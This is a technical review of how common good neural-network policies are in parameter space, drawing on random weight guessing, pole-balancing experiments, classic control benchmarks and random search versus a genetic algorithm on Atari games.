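# How common are good policies in parameter space? Evidence from random search, neuroevolution and weight-agnostic networks

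## Policies as points in parameter space

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. In much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, a neural network computes the policy. The network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. For a fixed architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect), the weights determine the policy. Each setting of the weights is a point in a parameter space with one dimension per weight. Most of these points give useless policies. The proportion of good policies is a property of the space and does not depend on how well a training method searches it. Researchers have studied this proportion by choosing weights at random, by evolving them, and by adding noise to the weights of networks that already work.

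A standard small example is balancing a pole on a cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a reference page in a library of test environments, describes the task. A hinge joins the pole to the cart, which moves on a frictionless track. At each time step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each run of the task, called an episode, begins with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the return, the total reward over an episode, is the number of steps the policy lasted. The page sets the passing mark at 475.

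The smallest network for this task has eight weights, four for each action. It multiplies the four observations by the four "left" weights and adds up the results, does the same with the "right" weights, and pushes the cart in the direction with the larger sum. Some settings of the weights push the cart toward the side the pole is falling toward, which helps keep the pole upright. Reversing the sign of all eight weights in such a setting makes the cart drive out from under the pole.

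Larger networks put hidden layers between the inputs and outputs. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (a bias) to each, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The last layer has one output per action, and the policy chooses the action with the largest output. Gradient descent usually finds the weights and biases by adjusting them in many small steps, but in this paper a language model writes them directly. The same weights and biases give the same policy whichever method produced them.

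### Solution density

Write θ for a setting of the weights and R(θ) for the return of the policy it gives. Choose a sampling distribution, meaning a probability distribution from which to draw θ, and a threshold s that counts as good. The solution density is then

p(s) = P(R(θ) ≥ s), with θ drawn from the sampling distribution.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured the difficulty of control tasks in this way, as the probability mass in weight space that belongs to acceptable solutions. Cart-pole episodes start from random positions, so the same weights can score well in one episode and badly in the next. Oller and colleagues ran each network for 20 episodes and used the mean score. With a single episode per network, p would also include policies that scored well by luck.

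The sampling distribution is part of the definition because "share of the volume" has no meaning without it. Parameter space is unbounded, so its total volume is infinite. The good region usually has infinite volume too, which makes the share infinity over infinity. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves the output unchanged for every input. Applied to a small box of weight settings that all perform about equally well, this rescaling produces an equally good box with α^(n₁ − n₂) times the volume, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the layers differ in size, that volume grows without limit as α goes to infinity (when n₁ is larger) or to zero (when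 n₂ is larger). If they are the same size, suitable values of α give infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume. In both cases the good region's total volume is infinite. The paper challenges a theory about why trained classifiers generalise, but its argument rests on the rescaled network computing the same function, so it also applies to policy networks of this form, whether the policy is good or bad.

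The problem also occurs in practice. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found regions of infinite volume in a network that classifies handwritten digits, because some pixels are blank in every test image and the weights attached to them can take any value. They therefore measured regions using the distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn before training. That distribution has a total mass of 1, so every region has a finite measure, equal to the probability that a random draw lands in it.

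How common good policies are depends on the distribution from which the parameters are drawn. For example, a controller might have a single weight and work only when that weight is between 1 and 2. If the weight is drawn uniformly between 1 and 10, the controller works 11 percent of the time. If the upper limit is raised to 100, it works 1 percent of the time. If the range stays at 1 to 10 but the logarithm of the weight is drawn uniformly, it works 30 percent of the time. Dinh and colleagues make the general point that reparameterizing a network can change the geometry of its parameter space almost at will without changing the functions it can represent.

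How much this matters in a given experiment has to be tested. For the eight-weight cart-pole network, the width of a Gaussian centred on zero makes no difference, because multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change which sum is larger. The width can matter when the network has hidden units that flatten out at high inputs, because small weights keep those units nearly linear and large weights make them act like switches. Oller and colleagues used units of that kind, found almost the same results with uniform and Gaussian weights, and saw no need to tune the scale. Their networks had at most a few dozen weights, however, and they add that the range could be critical for other applications and network sizes.

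The density also depends on the task, the threshold and the architecture. An older version of cart-pole stops at 200 steps and has a passing mark of 195, so a policy that always drops the pole at step 300 gets a perfect score there but fails the current version. With the same network and the same draws, p is therefore at least as high in the older version. The architecture determines which policies are possible. A network without hidden layers can express only rules that compare two weighted sums, and if no such rule solves a task, p is zero however one draws the weights.

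Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, use the name "solution density" for a narrower quantity. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weights of a pretrained language model and measure how often the score rises by at least a margin m. The formula has the same form as p(s), but the draws all fall close to weights that training has already found, and the threshold is relative to the score of those weights. This density can be high even if the density from scratch is extremely small, and Gan and Isola call the chance of guessing a ChatGPT-like model from nothing "astronomically small".

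### The arithmetic of guessing

If each draw succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that N draws all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The first success takes 1/p draws on average. For the smallest cart-pole network, Oller and colleagues found p to be a little over 3 percent, so the first success takes about 33 draws on average, and 100 draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. When p is small, about 37 percent of searches still have no success after the average of 1/p draws, and a 95 percent chance of success requires roughly 3/p draws.

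The same equation also gives an upper bound on p when every draw fails. After N failures, the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the solution is about 3/N, so 10,000 failed draws put p below 0.0003 at that confidence level. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

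Failures alone, however, set no lower bound on p, the probability that a random guess succeeds. Ten thousand failures are about what one would expect whether p is one in ten million, one in 10^500 or exactly zero. For large networks, where random guessing may never succeed, the method can give an upper bound on p but not an estimate.

Densities that small are easier to handle as logarithms. The number of bits of selection needed to reach the threshold is −log₂ p, which is about 5 for p = 3 percent and about 20 for one in a million. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of random draws. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed this as a general measure of how strongly a process has steered toward an outcome, calculated as −log₂ of the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching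 the second best of eight outcomes, where the share is one quarter and the measure is 2 bits. A commenter on that essay objects that the whole problem is choosing the default distribution, which describes outcomes when nobody is optimising. With network weights, the experimenter can at least write this distribution down, but the number of bits still depends on it, as p does.

The bits measure how much of parameter space good policies occupy, but not how performance varies in the space around them. They therefore don't measure the effort needed to find a good policy, and one that would take longer than the age of the universe to guess can be quick to train.

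### From weight settings to policies

Many points in parameter space give the same policy. In the eight-weight network, scaling up all the weights by the same factor, or adding the same four numbers to the "left" and the "right" weights, never changes an action. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the name "parameter-function map" to the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. They defined it for supervised learning, where the function assigns labels to inputs. For a policy, the inputs are observations and the labels are actions.

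The map turns a distribution over weights into a distribution over functions. The probability of a function f, written P(f), is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) calls this the a-priori probability of f. When the functions are policies, this distribution is the prior over policies, which gives the probability of each policy when weights are drawn at random, before any selection for return. "Prior" can also refer to the distribution over weights. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) uses it this way when it describes random guessing as drawing θ from a prior p(θ). The experimenter chooses p(θ), and that choice and the architecture together determine the prior over policies.

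Solution density is the total probability, under this prior, of all policies whose return reaches s. It doesn't show how that probability is divided among the policies. Two architectures could both have p = 3 percent on cart-pole while nearly all the successes of one follow a single crude rule and those of the other are spread over thousands of rules. The full prior is also harder to measure than solution density. Valle Pérez and colleagues could count how often each function came up because their test network had seven yes-or-no inputs, and so only 128 possible input combinations. Cart-pole observations are continuous, and two random networks will hardly ever agree on every one of them, so one can count policies only by comparing their actions on a finite list of observations.

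### What goes by the name of random search

Independent guessing draws every weight setting from the same fixed distribution, regardless of earlier scores, and keeps the best. It is the only procedure called random search that estimates the density p directly. If k of N draws reach the threshold, k/N is an unbiased estimate of p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With p at 3 percent and N at 10,000, the standard error is under 0.2 percentage points.

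Oller and colleagues call this method pure random search. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same name for a method that nudges the current weights both ways along a random direction, compares the returns, and moves the weights toward the better side before trying again. Recht traces the idea to Rastrigin, whose main example was an inverted pendulum, a system similar to the pole on the cart. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses a method from the same family, which also includes evolution strategies and genetic algorithms. In all of these adaptive searches, past scores determine where to sample next. Oller and colleagues prefer to call such methods "randomized search", arguing that they learn step by step much as gradient descent does.

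A made-up case shows why the difference matters. Suppose a controller has 40 weights and its return is the number of weights with the correct sign. Only one combination of signs is perfect, so if each sign is drawn as an independent fair coin toss, p is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. A search that flips one sign at a time and keeps each improvement finds that combination in at most 40 flips. It succeeds quickly because each correct flip raises the return, so its success is not evidence that perfect settings are common. The same search would also work with 4,000 weights, where p would be 2^−4000.

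A search over architectures changes the parameter space itself. It adds and removes units and connections, tests each candidate network with some choice of weights, and keeps the architectures that do well. One can draw random weights for the winner and get a valid measurement of p for that network, but the search picked it because it scores well under such draws, so the result doesn't indicate the density of good policies in an ordinary network. Weight-agnostic networks, which perform a task when all their connections share one value, add a complication because the settings with equal weights form a line through parameter space, and a line has no volume in two or more dimensions.

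## Guessing the weights of small networks on simple control tasks

Independent guessing entered neural-network research as a check on published results. In the 1990s, several groups were developing ways to train recurrent networks, which feed part of their output back in and can therefore carry information from the start of a sequence to its end. The groups compared their methods on a shared set of small problems with long sequences, where gradient descent does badly. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) reported that guessing the weights solved such problems faster than the methods other researchers had used the problems to promote. *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, 1999) then examined the problems one at a time.

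Their procedure draws every weight uniformly between −100 and 100 and runs the network on 100 training sequences, each 500 to 600 steps long. It repeats this with new weights until a network classifies all 100 sequences correctly. If a good network is defined as one with a perfect score on the training set, the average number of guesses estimates 1/p. The networks found this way also classified at least 99 percent of new sequences correctly.

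In the latch problem, the network has to remember which of two values a sequence began with, despite the noise that follows. The simplest version has three free parameters. Guessing solved it in 6 tries on average, against 1,600 for several methods in an earlier comparison. Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that when weights are guessed from a range as wide as −100 to 100, getting the signs right is almost enough, and three parameters have only eight combinations of signs. The parity problem, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of 1s, took about 2,900 guesses with one hidden unit. A network with ten hidden units took about as many, but only 250 once the researchers removed each hidden unit's connection to itself. This network still had about 40 weights, so a larger parameter space doesn't always have a lower density of solutions.

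Small changes to the problems made guessing much slower. Adding noise to the parity inputs raised the average from 2,906 guesses to 41,400. In another problem, the network had to recognise how a sequence began. Guessing took around 1,000 tries when the beginning was a single number and around 68,000 when it was a pattern of three numbers. A competing training method needed 2,900 for the three-number pattern.

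Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded that solutions to many of these benchmarks are dense in weight space, and that such problems are not convincing benchmarks. They recommended guessing as a first test of a benchmark's difficulty, not as a way to train networks, and advised researchers to design new benchmarks on which it fails. They argued that realistic tasks need either many weights or very precise ones, and that guessing is hopeless in both cases.

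### Five classic control tasks

Two decades later, Oller and colleagues applied the same test to benchmarks from reinforcement learning. They chose five small tasks that researchers often use to test new algorithms:

- **CartPole** is the pole-balancing task in its older version, which stops at 200 steps.
- **MountainCar** puts a car in a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight out, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. It loses a point per step until it reaches the goal, for at most 200 steps.
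- **MountainCarContinuous** lets the policy choose how hard to push. It charges for effort and pays 100 points at the goal.
- **Acrobot** is a two-link arm that hangs down and has to swing its free end above a set height, losing a point per step until it does.
- **Pendulum** asks the policy to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, with a penalty at every step for angle, speed and effort.

For each task they used three architectures: no hidden layer (a linear network), one hidden layer of four units, and two hidden layers of four units each. The units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1. For each architecture they drew 10,000 weight settings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ran each network for 20 episodes without training, and recorded its mean score. They then repeated the experiment with biases. The networks had between 2 and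 63 weights, counting biases.

The score that counts as solving each task comes from public leaderboards. For comparison, *Policy Information Capacity* gives training results for 23 combinations of standard algorithms and settings per task. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Solved score | Best guess, no biases | Best guess, with biases | Best trained set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
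| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 | 74.2 | 95.9 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −136.3 | −97.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −72.8 | −64.8 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −797.0 | −128.6 |

CartPole is the only task on which good networks are common. More than 3 percent of the linear networks solved it. The exact passing mark hardly affects this figure. The number of networks falls steadily as the score rises from 10 to 190, then jumps in the last bin, from 195 to 200. That bin contains every policy that would have kept the pole up beyond the 200-step limit.

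No guess solved MountainCar, Acrobot or Pendulum. With 10,000 failures for each architecture, the rule of 3/N puts p below 0.0003 at 95 percent confidence. Pooling the 60,000 failures from all six architectures, three without biases and three with them, puts the average of their densities below 0.00005. The best of 10,000 noisy averages tends to overstate how good its policy is, yet even the best scores fell short of the threshold.

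Oller and colleagues nevertheless list MountainCar among the tasks that simple networks, or even linear ones, can solve. Their best MountainCar network was linear and took about 120 steps to reach the goal, ten more than their threshold allows. Their claim is therefore true only if reaching the goal counts as solving the task, even when the network misses the threshold.

On Acrobot, the density p of good policies depends heavily on the threshold. No guess reached the leaderboard's threshold of −60, which puts p below 0.0003, and none of the 23 trained set-ups reached it either. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, sets the task's reward threshold at −100. In all six kinds of network, the best 0.1% of guesses scored about −82 or better, so p is at least 0.001 with that threshold.

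### Biases and hidden layers

Biases made guessing less successful on most of the tasks, most of all on MountainCar. Without biases, the top 0.1% of networks reached the goal in about 150 steps or fewer. With biases, the score at the same rank was −200, which means the car never reached the goal.

A likely cause is that the inputs are small. In MountainCar, the car's speed never exceeds 0.07 and its starting position is around −0.5, while a bias drawn from the same distribution as the weights typically has a size near 1. The bias can easily outweigh everything the network observes, which makes the car push the same way at every step. Acrobot fits this explanation. Its observations include the cosines of the joint angles, which are close to 1 when the arm hangs down, so even networks without biases start with nearly constant inputs. The best Acrobot scores were slightly higher with biases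 for all three architectures, although Oller and colleagues describe the harm from biases as systematic across all the environments.

A network without biases is the same as one whose biases are all zero, so adding biases removes no good policy from the parameter space. It lowers p because random draws seldom put all the biases close to zero.

Hidden layers had their clearest effect on MountainCarContinuous. The best linear network scored zero, the return for doing nothing. One hidden layer raised the best score to 44.0 and two raised it to 96.1. About ten of the 10,000 networks with two hidden layers scored 73.5 or more, so the fraction that reached the passing mark of 90 is roughly between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand.

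A linear policy can also get the car to the goal by pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving, which takes a large weight on speed and almost none on position. With a speed weight of 1, however, the speed adds at most 0.07 to the sum that sets the force, and a standard normal distribution almost never produces a weight of 20 or 50. Hidden layers make high sensitivity to speed more likely, because the sensitivity is then a sum of products of weights. For small inputs, its standard deviation is 1 in the linear network, 2 with one hidden layer and 4 with two. At least part of the benefit of depth may therefore come from larger effective weights. Drawing the linear network's two weights from a much wider distribution would test this. The choice of scale, which Oller and colleagues saw no need to tune, probably matters for this task.

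The same task shows that a rare policy can be easier to guess than to learn. Sixteen of the 23 trained set-ups ended with a return of zero. A policy that pushes without reaching the goal scores worse than one that does nothing, so a method that improves step by step tends to settle on doing nothing. Guessing avoids this problem because each draw is independent of earlier scores.

### Working through CartPole

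The linear CartPole network is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its weights, in the order position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, are as follows:

- left: (0.2, −0.5, −0.9, −0.4)
- right: (0.6, 0.3, 1.1, 1.0)

Suppose also that the observation is (0.02, −0.01, 0.03, −0.02), so the pole leans slightly to the right and is swinging slowly back. The left sum is −0.010 and the right sum is 0.022, so the network pushes right.

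The action depends only on the difference between the two sums. Subtracting the left weights from the right ones gives four numbers, u = (0.4, 0.8, 2.0, 1.4), and the policy pushes right whenever the sum of the observations weighted by u is positive. Here that sum is 0.032, so the policy pushes right. The length of u doesn't affect the action, so the eight weights reduce to a direction in four-dimensional space, or equivalently a point on a sphere.

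If the eight weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and the same standard deviation, u is equally likely to point in any direction. The solution density is then the share of the sphere's surface that good directions cover. This share is well defined because the surface is finite.

A share of 3 percent allows large errors in direction. If the good directions formed a single round patch on the sphere in four-dimensional space, the patch would extend about 30 degrees from its centre. On a circle, an arc with 3 percent of the circumference extends only about 5 degrees to each side of its centre.

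The signs of u also give a rough estimate of the density. The policy should push right when the pole leans right and when it is falling right, so the last two components should be positive. To keep balancing indefinitely, the first two should be positive as well. When the cart is too far right, a further push to the right tips the pole left, and the cart can then follow it back toward the centre. A random direction has all four signs right one time in 16, or about 6 percent. The measured density is roughly half that. The match is only approximate because a policy with a small error in the first two components can still balance the pole for 200 steps, and one with the right signs can fail if the components' sizes are badly unequal.

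The same tolerance gives a much lower density of good policies in a larger space. A patch that extends 30 degrees from its centre covers about 3 percent of a sphere in 4 dimensions, but less than a trillionth of one in 40 dimensions. Guessing can therefore become hopeless even when no single weight has to be more precise than before. The relevant dimension is the number of directions that affect the return, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. This network has eight weights, but only three directions affect its return.

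### Harder versions of pole balancing

Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008) measured how many random guesses it takes to find a successful network as pole balancing gets harder. They made the task harder by adding a second, shorter pole to the cart and by hiding the velocities, which forces the network to work them out from earlier observations. A network had to balance for 100,000 steps, more than half an hour of simulated time. The figures for guessing are averages over 50 searches, and each density is one divided by the average number of guesses.

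| Task | Guesses needed | Implied density | Fastest other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | 199 | 0.5% | 98 |
| One pole, velocities hidden | 8,557 | 0.01% | 127 |
| Two poles | 474,329 | 0.0002% | 895 |
| Two poles, velocities hidden | 415,209 | 0.0002% | 1,249 |

The density for one pole is about a sixth of the CartPole figure, although the pole has to stay up 500 times as long. The comparison is loose because Gomez and colleagues also let the network choose the size of the force and started every episode from the same angle. Still, it suggests that many guessed policies that last 200 steps could last much longer.

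Hiding the velocities made good networks more than 40 times rarer with one pole but made no clear difference with two, since the gap between the last two averages is within sampling error. One possible reason is that a network can keep two poles up by swinging them back and forth, without working out the velocities. A score designed to exclude such solutions raised the average number of guesses needed to 1,232,296.

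Going from one pole to two, with all velocities visible, multiplied the number of random guesses needed to find a successful policy by about 2,400. This raised the selection required from about 8 bits to about 19. The number of attempts needed by the fastest other method rose only about ninefold. Good policies had become extremely rare, but a method that learns from earlier scores could still find them fairly easily.

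### Are good policies common, or are the benchmarks easy?

The researchers who ran these experiments treated a high density of good policies as a flaw in the benchmark. Gomez and colleagues hoped their results would end the use of the single-pole task as a test of learning systems, and Oller and colleagues call CartPole trivial. The same numbers could also support the more general claim that good policies take up a substantial share of parameter space. Both interpretations are consistent with the 3 percent figure for CartPole, but they lead to different predictions for other tasks.

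The evidence favours the first reading. CartPole was the only one of the five control tasks where more than one in a hundred networks reached the leaderboard threshold. In MountainCarContinuous, at most one in a thousand did, whatever the kind of network, and in the other three tasks none did. The tasks are also not a neutral sample. Oller and colleagues say that researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are solvable, which if anything should favour tasks where good policies are common. Small changes, such as adding noise or a second pole, made good networks tens to thousands of times rarer.

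A benchmark that guessing solves can still distinguish between methods, so it isn't trivial in that sense. On the single-pole task, guessing needed 199 tries, while one policy-gradient method needed 28,779 and an older method that learns a policy and a value estimate together needed 189,500. Such a task can reveal that a method does worse than random guessing, but success on it doesn't show that a method is powerful. Schmidhuber and colleagues add that a problem that guessing solves with one architecture may still be a useful test for another.

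A low density also does not prove that a benchmark is hard. The two-pole results are one counterexample, and *Policy Information Capacity* provides another kind of evidence. Over 13 tasks, the average score of guessed networks had almost no correlation (0.14) with the average score of trained ones.

That paper also tried guessing on harder tasks, including simulated robots with up to 376 inputs, using 56,000 networks for each task. It reports averages and measures of spread, but not the share of networks above a passing score. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average guess was 0.7 percent of the way from the worst guess to the best score on record. This suggests that good hopping policies are rare, but not how rare, because the average would barely change if a handful of the 56,000 networks hopped well. More recently, *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic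 Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) questioned whether statistics from guessed policies are a sound measure of difficulty for robots.

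## Random search and a genetic algorithm on Atari games

The networks in the classic control experiments took a handful of numbers as input and had a few dozen weights. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested random search on networks with over 4 million weights that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The team, at Uber AI Labs, wanted to know whether a simple genetic algorithm could train networks of that size, and used random search as a control to rule out that the algorithm was merely drawing lucky samples. On a few games, the best randomly sampled networks scored higher than networks trained with well-known methods. Such and colleagues concluded that solutions of increasing quality are "unexpectedly dense".

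### The algorithm and its control

The games run on the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The network receives the current screen and three earlier ones and outputs a joystick action. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, feed a layer of 512 hidden units. Nearly all the weights are on the connections into that layer. The architecture comes from DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 system that learns to predict the future reward of each action.

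An episode is one full game of at most 20,000 frames, and it opens with up to 30 steps in which the joystick does nothing. Each run had a budget of about one billion frames. The genetic algorithm spent them as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 networks at random. All biases start at zero. Each connection weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the number of connections into the unit.
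2. Play one episode with each network and record the game score.
3. Keep the 20 networks with the highest scores as parents (truncation selection).
4. Play 30 more episodes with each of the top ten, and copy the one with the best average unchanged into the next generation (elitism).
5. Produce 1,000 offspring. Each is a copy of a randomly chosen parent, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.002 added to every weight (mutation).
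6. Go back to step 2 with the new generation, until the frames run out.

Many genetic algorithms also mix the weights of two parents, a step known as crossover. This one doesn't.

The random-search control repeats step 1 and keeps the best network. The instructions in yaricom (2019), *deep-ne-gpu*, a copy of Uber's code, describe it as the genetic algorithm with no parents. Each network is therefore an independent guess, so the results bear directly on how common good policies are. Such and colleagues ran each method five times on each game and reported the median run.

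### Where guessing won and lost

The table shows eight of the 13 games. A3C is a policy-gradient method, which makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Evolution strategies shift the weights toward random changes that scored well. The human scores come from *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a later Atari agent.

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Human |
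|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 4,335 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 | −4,337 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,188 |
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 143 | 263 | 1,720 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 | 3,035 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 | 742 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 | 861 |
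| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 | 42,055 |

Across the 13 games, random search outscored DQN on three (Frostbite, Skiing and Venture), evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. When it lost, the margin was often wide. DQN scored more than six times as much on Assault, more than eleven times as much on Seaquest and twenty times as much on Enduro. The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, and the difference was statistically significant on nine.

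Such and colleagues chose nine games because evolution strategies had done notably well or badly on them, then added four more in alphabetical order: Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis. Random search's wins were all among the first nine games, and it lost to DQN, A3C and evolution strategies on the other four.

The conditions also differed between methods. DQN's scores come from training on 200 million frames, a fifth of what random search used, although DQN took seven to ten days to run and random search took only hours. A3C's scores come from episodes that start in the middle of human games, which is harder than starting after a few idle steps. Such and colleagues acknowledge both differences and call the comparisons preliminary.

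### The policy that built igloos

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo brick by brick by jumping across rows of drifting icebergs, and earns a large reward for entering the finished igloo. In less than an hour, random search found a network that jumped down four rows of icebergs and back up three times while avoiding enemies, then went straight into the completed igloo. The network did the same on the next, harder level and collected food for extra points. It scored 3,620 in that game.

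A high score in one game could come from a lucky sequence of moves that doesn't depend on what's on the screen. Such and colleagues therefore tested the network in 200 more episodes, each starting with a random period of idling. Its median score was 3,170.

This test is weaker than one with 200 independent episodes. The emulator has no randomness of its own, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out. If the network always takes the action with the highest output, the number of idle steps determines the rest of the game. With zero to 30 idle steps, at most 31 different games are possible, so the 200 episodes must contain many repeats. The reported confidence interval for the median runs from 2,580 to 3,170, and its upper end equals the median, as one would expect if many episodes had the same score. The network still coped with icebergs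 in a range of starting positions, which would be hard to do with a fixed list of moves.

### How rare the best guesses were

A run of a billion frames, with at most 20,000 per episode, contains at least 50,000 episodes. If each episode tests a new network, the run's best score is in roughly the top 1 in 50,000 of all draws. It gives almost no information about a typical draw, which might score no better than choosing actions at random (65 points on Frostbite).

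The Frostbite result allows a closer estimate. The median score of five runs was 1,164, so three of the five found a network at least that good, and a run's chance of doing so is somewhere near one half. If p is the probability that a random network scores that well and N is the number of networks tested in a run, setting (1 − p)^N = 1/2 gives p ≈ 0.69/N. Random search presumably re-tests its top ten networks, as the genetic algorithm does, which adds 300 episodes for every 1,000 networks. The guaranteed 50,000 episodes then cover about 38,000 networks, so p is about 1 in 55,000.

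However, most Frostbite games end well before the 20,000-frame limit. In its longer runs, the genetic algorithm completed a median of 1,016 generations in six billion frames, or about 170,000 networks per billion frames. At that pace, p would be about 1 in 245,000. Reaching 1,164 points therefore takes roughly 16 to 18 bits of selection. With only five runs, the estimated density could be off by a factor of about four in either direction. The true density could also be somewhat higher, because a good network that had a bad first episode would never reach the re-test.

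The policy that builds igloos is even rarer. The median run scored only 1,164, so at most two of the five runs can have found a policy as good as that one. Together, the five runs tried at least 190,000 networks, which suggests a density of at most about 1 in 100,000.

Good policies are more common when the score required to count as good is lower. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm's median score passed DQN's final score in the first generation, before it had selected any parents. That score came from the best of 1,000 random networks, so the density of networks that beat DQN on those two games is probably at least about 1 in 1,400.

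These densities are high for a space of 4 million dimensions. Gomez and colleagues needed about 474,000 random guesses to find a small network that balances two poles, so networks that score 1,164 on Frostbite are probably no rarer, despite having far more weights. If good Frostbite networks had to lie within 30 degrees of some ideal direction in the 4-million-dimensional space, random guessing would never find one. The score must depend on a few coarse features of the weights, while everything else can vary widely. Sixteen independent yes-or-no conditions, each met by half of all draws, would give a density of about 1 in 65,000.

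### What the scores are worth

Whether such networks count as good depends on what their scores are compared with. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random joystick moves score 0 percent and a human reference player scores 100 percent. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes that player as someone with two hours of practice. The reference scores come from the original DQN work, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them.

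On this scale, random search reached 26 percent on Frostbite, which was also its median over the 13 games. It came closest to the human on Atlantis (84 percent), Assault (82) and Skiing (74), and was furthest from the human on Asteroids and Seaquest (about 1 percent each). The choice of comparison matters a lot on Assault, where random search scored less than a sixth of DQN's total but came near the human level. Random search looked so strong on Frostbite because DQN scored only 797 points there, which is 17 percent on this scale.

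The median run of random search did not reach the human score in any of the 13 games, so at least three of the five runs fell short in each game. For each game, this puts the share of human-level networks below about 1 in 23,000 at 95 percent confidence, not counting any that the first episode screened out. The genetic algorithm reached the human score on Atlantis, Frostbite and Kangaroo, and also on Assault and Venture when run for six billion frames.

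Trained agents have since scored far higher. The agent in *Agent57* averaged 541,281 on Frostbite, but it needed about 90 billion frames for results like this. After one billion frames, its scores were much closer to those of random search. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports these earlier scores alongside those of MEME, a more efficient successor. The table compares scores on five games after one billion frames, the budget random search had.

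| Game | Random search | Agent57 | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 143 | 330 | 14,369 |
| Assault | 649 | 1,183 | 46,636 |
| Asterix | 1,197 | 2,778 | 769,804 |
| Asteroids | 1,307 | 2,423 | 364,492 |
| Atlantis | 26,371 | 44,845 | 1,669,226 |

On all five games, Agent57 scored about twice as high as random search after a billion frames, while MEME scored between 60 and 640 times as high. LBC, the strongest agent in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, averages 11,236 percent on the human scale and 77 percent on a stricter scale where the human world record counts as 100 percent.

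A strong agent can still score lower than random search on a particular game. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, scores about 101 times as much as the human on Krull. But it scores only −29,968 on Skiing and 0.4 on Venture, and random search did better on both.

### Are good solutions "unexpectedly dense"?

Such and colleagues base this conclusion on both methods. They take the random search results to suggest that many good policies lie "near the origin" of parameter space, in the region that the initial distribution covers. They take the genetic algorithm's results to suggest that there is often a better network near a good one.

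The guessed networks have zero biases and ReLU hidden units, so, as in the linear cart-pole network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which output is largest. If the network takes the action with the largest output, then a network that plays exactly like the igloo builder exists at every nonzero distance from the origin, so distance can't explain why the igloo builder plays well.

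Other features of the initial distribution can matter a lot. It sets every bias to zero, which raised the density of good policies on most of the small control tasks, and it draws the weights independently. Garbus and Pollack (2025), in *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution*, instead gave the weights a shared pattern by building each weight matrix as the product of two much thinner random matrices. On a small language-modelling task, the best of the first 512 networks drawn this way did better than any network of the same shape evolved with independent weights over 300 generations. Evolution also reached higher scores on Frostbite with patterned weights. A Gaussian with independent weights would never produce such matrices, because they have zero volume in the full parameter space.

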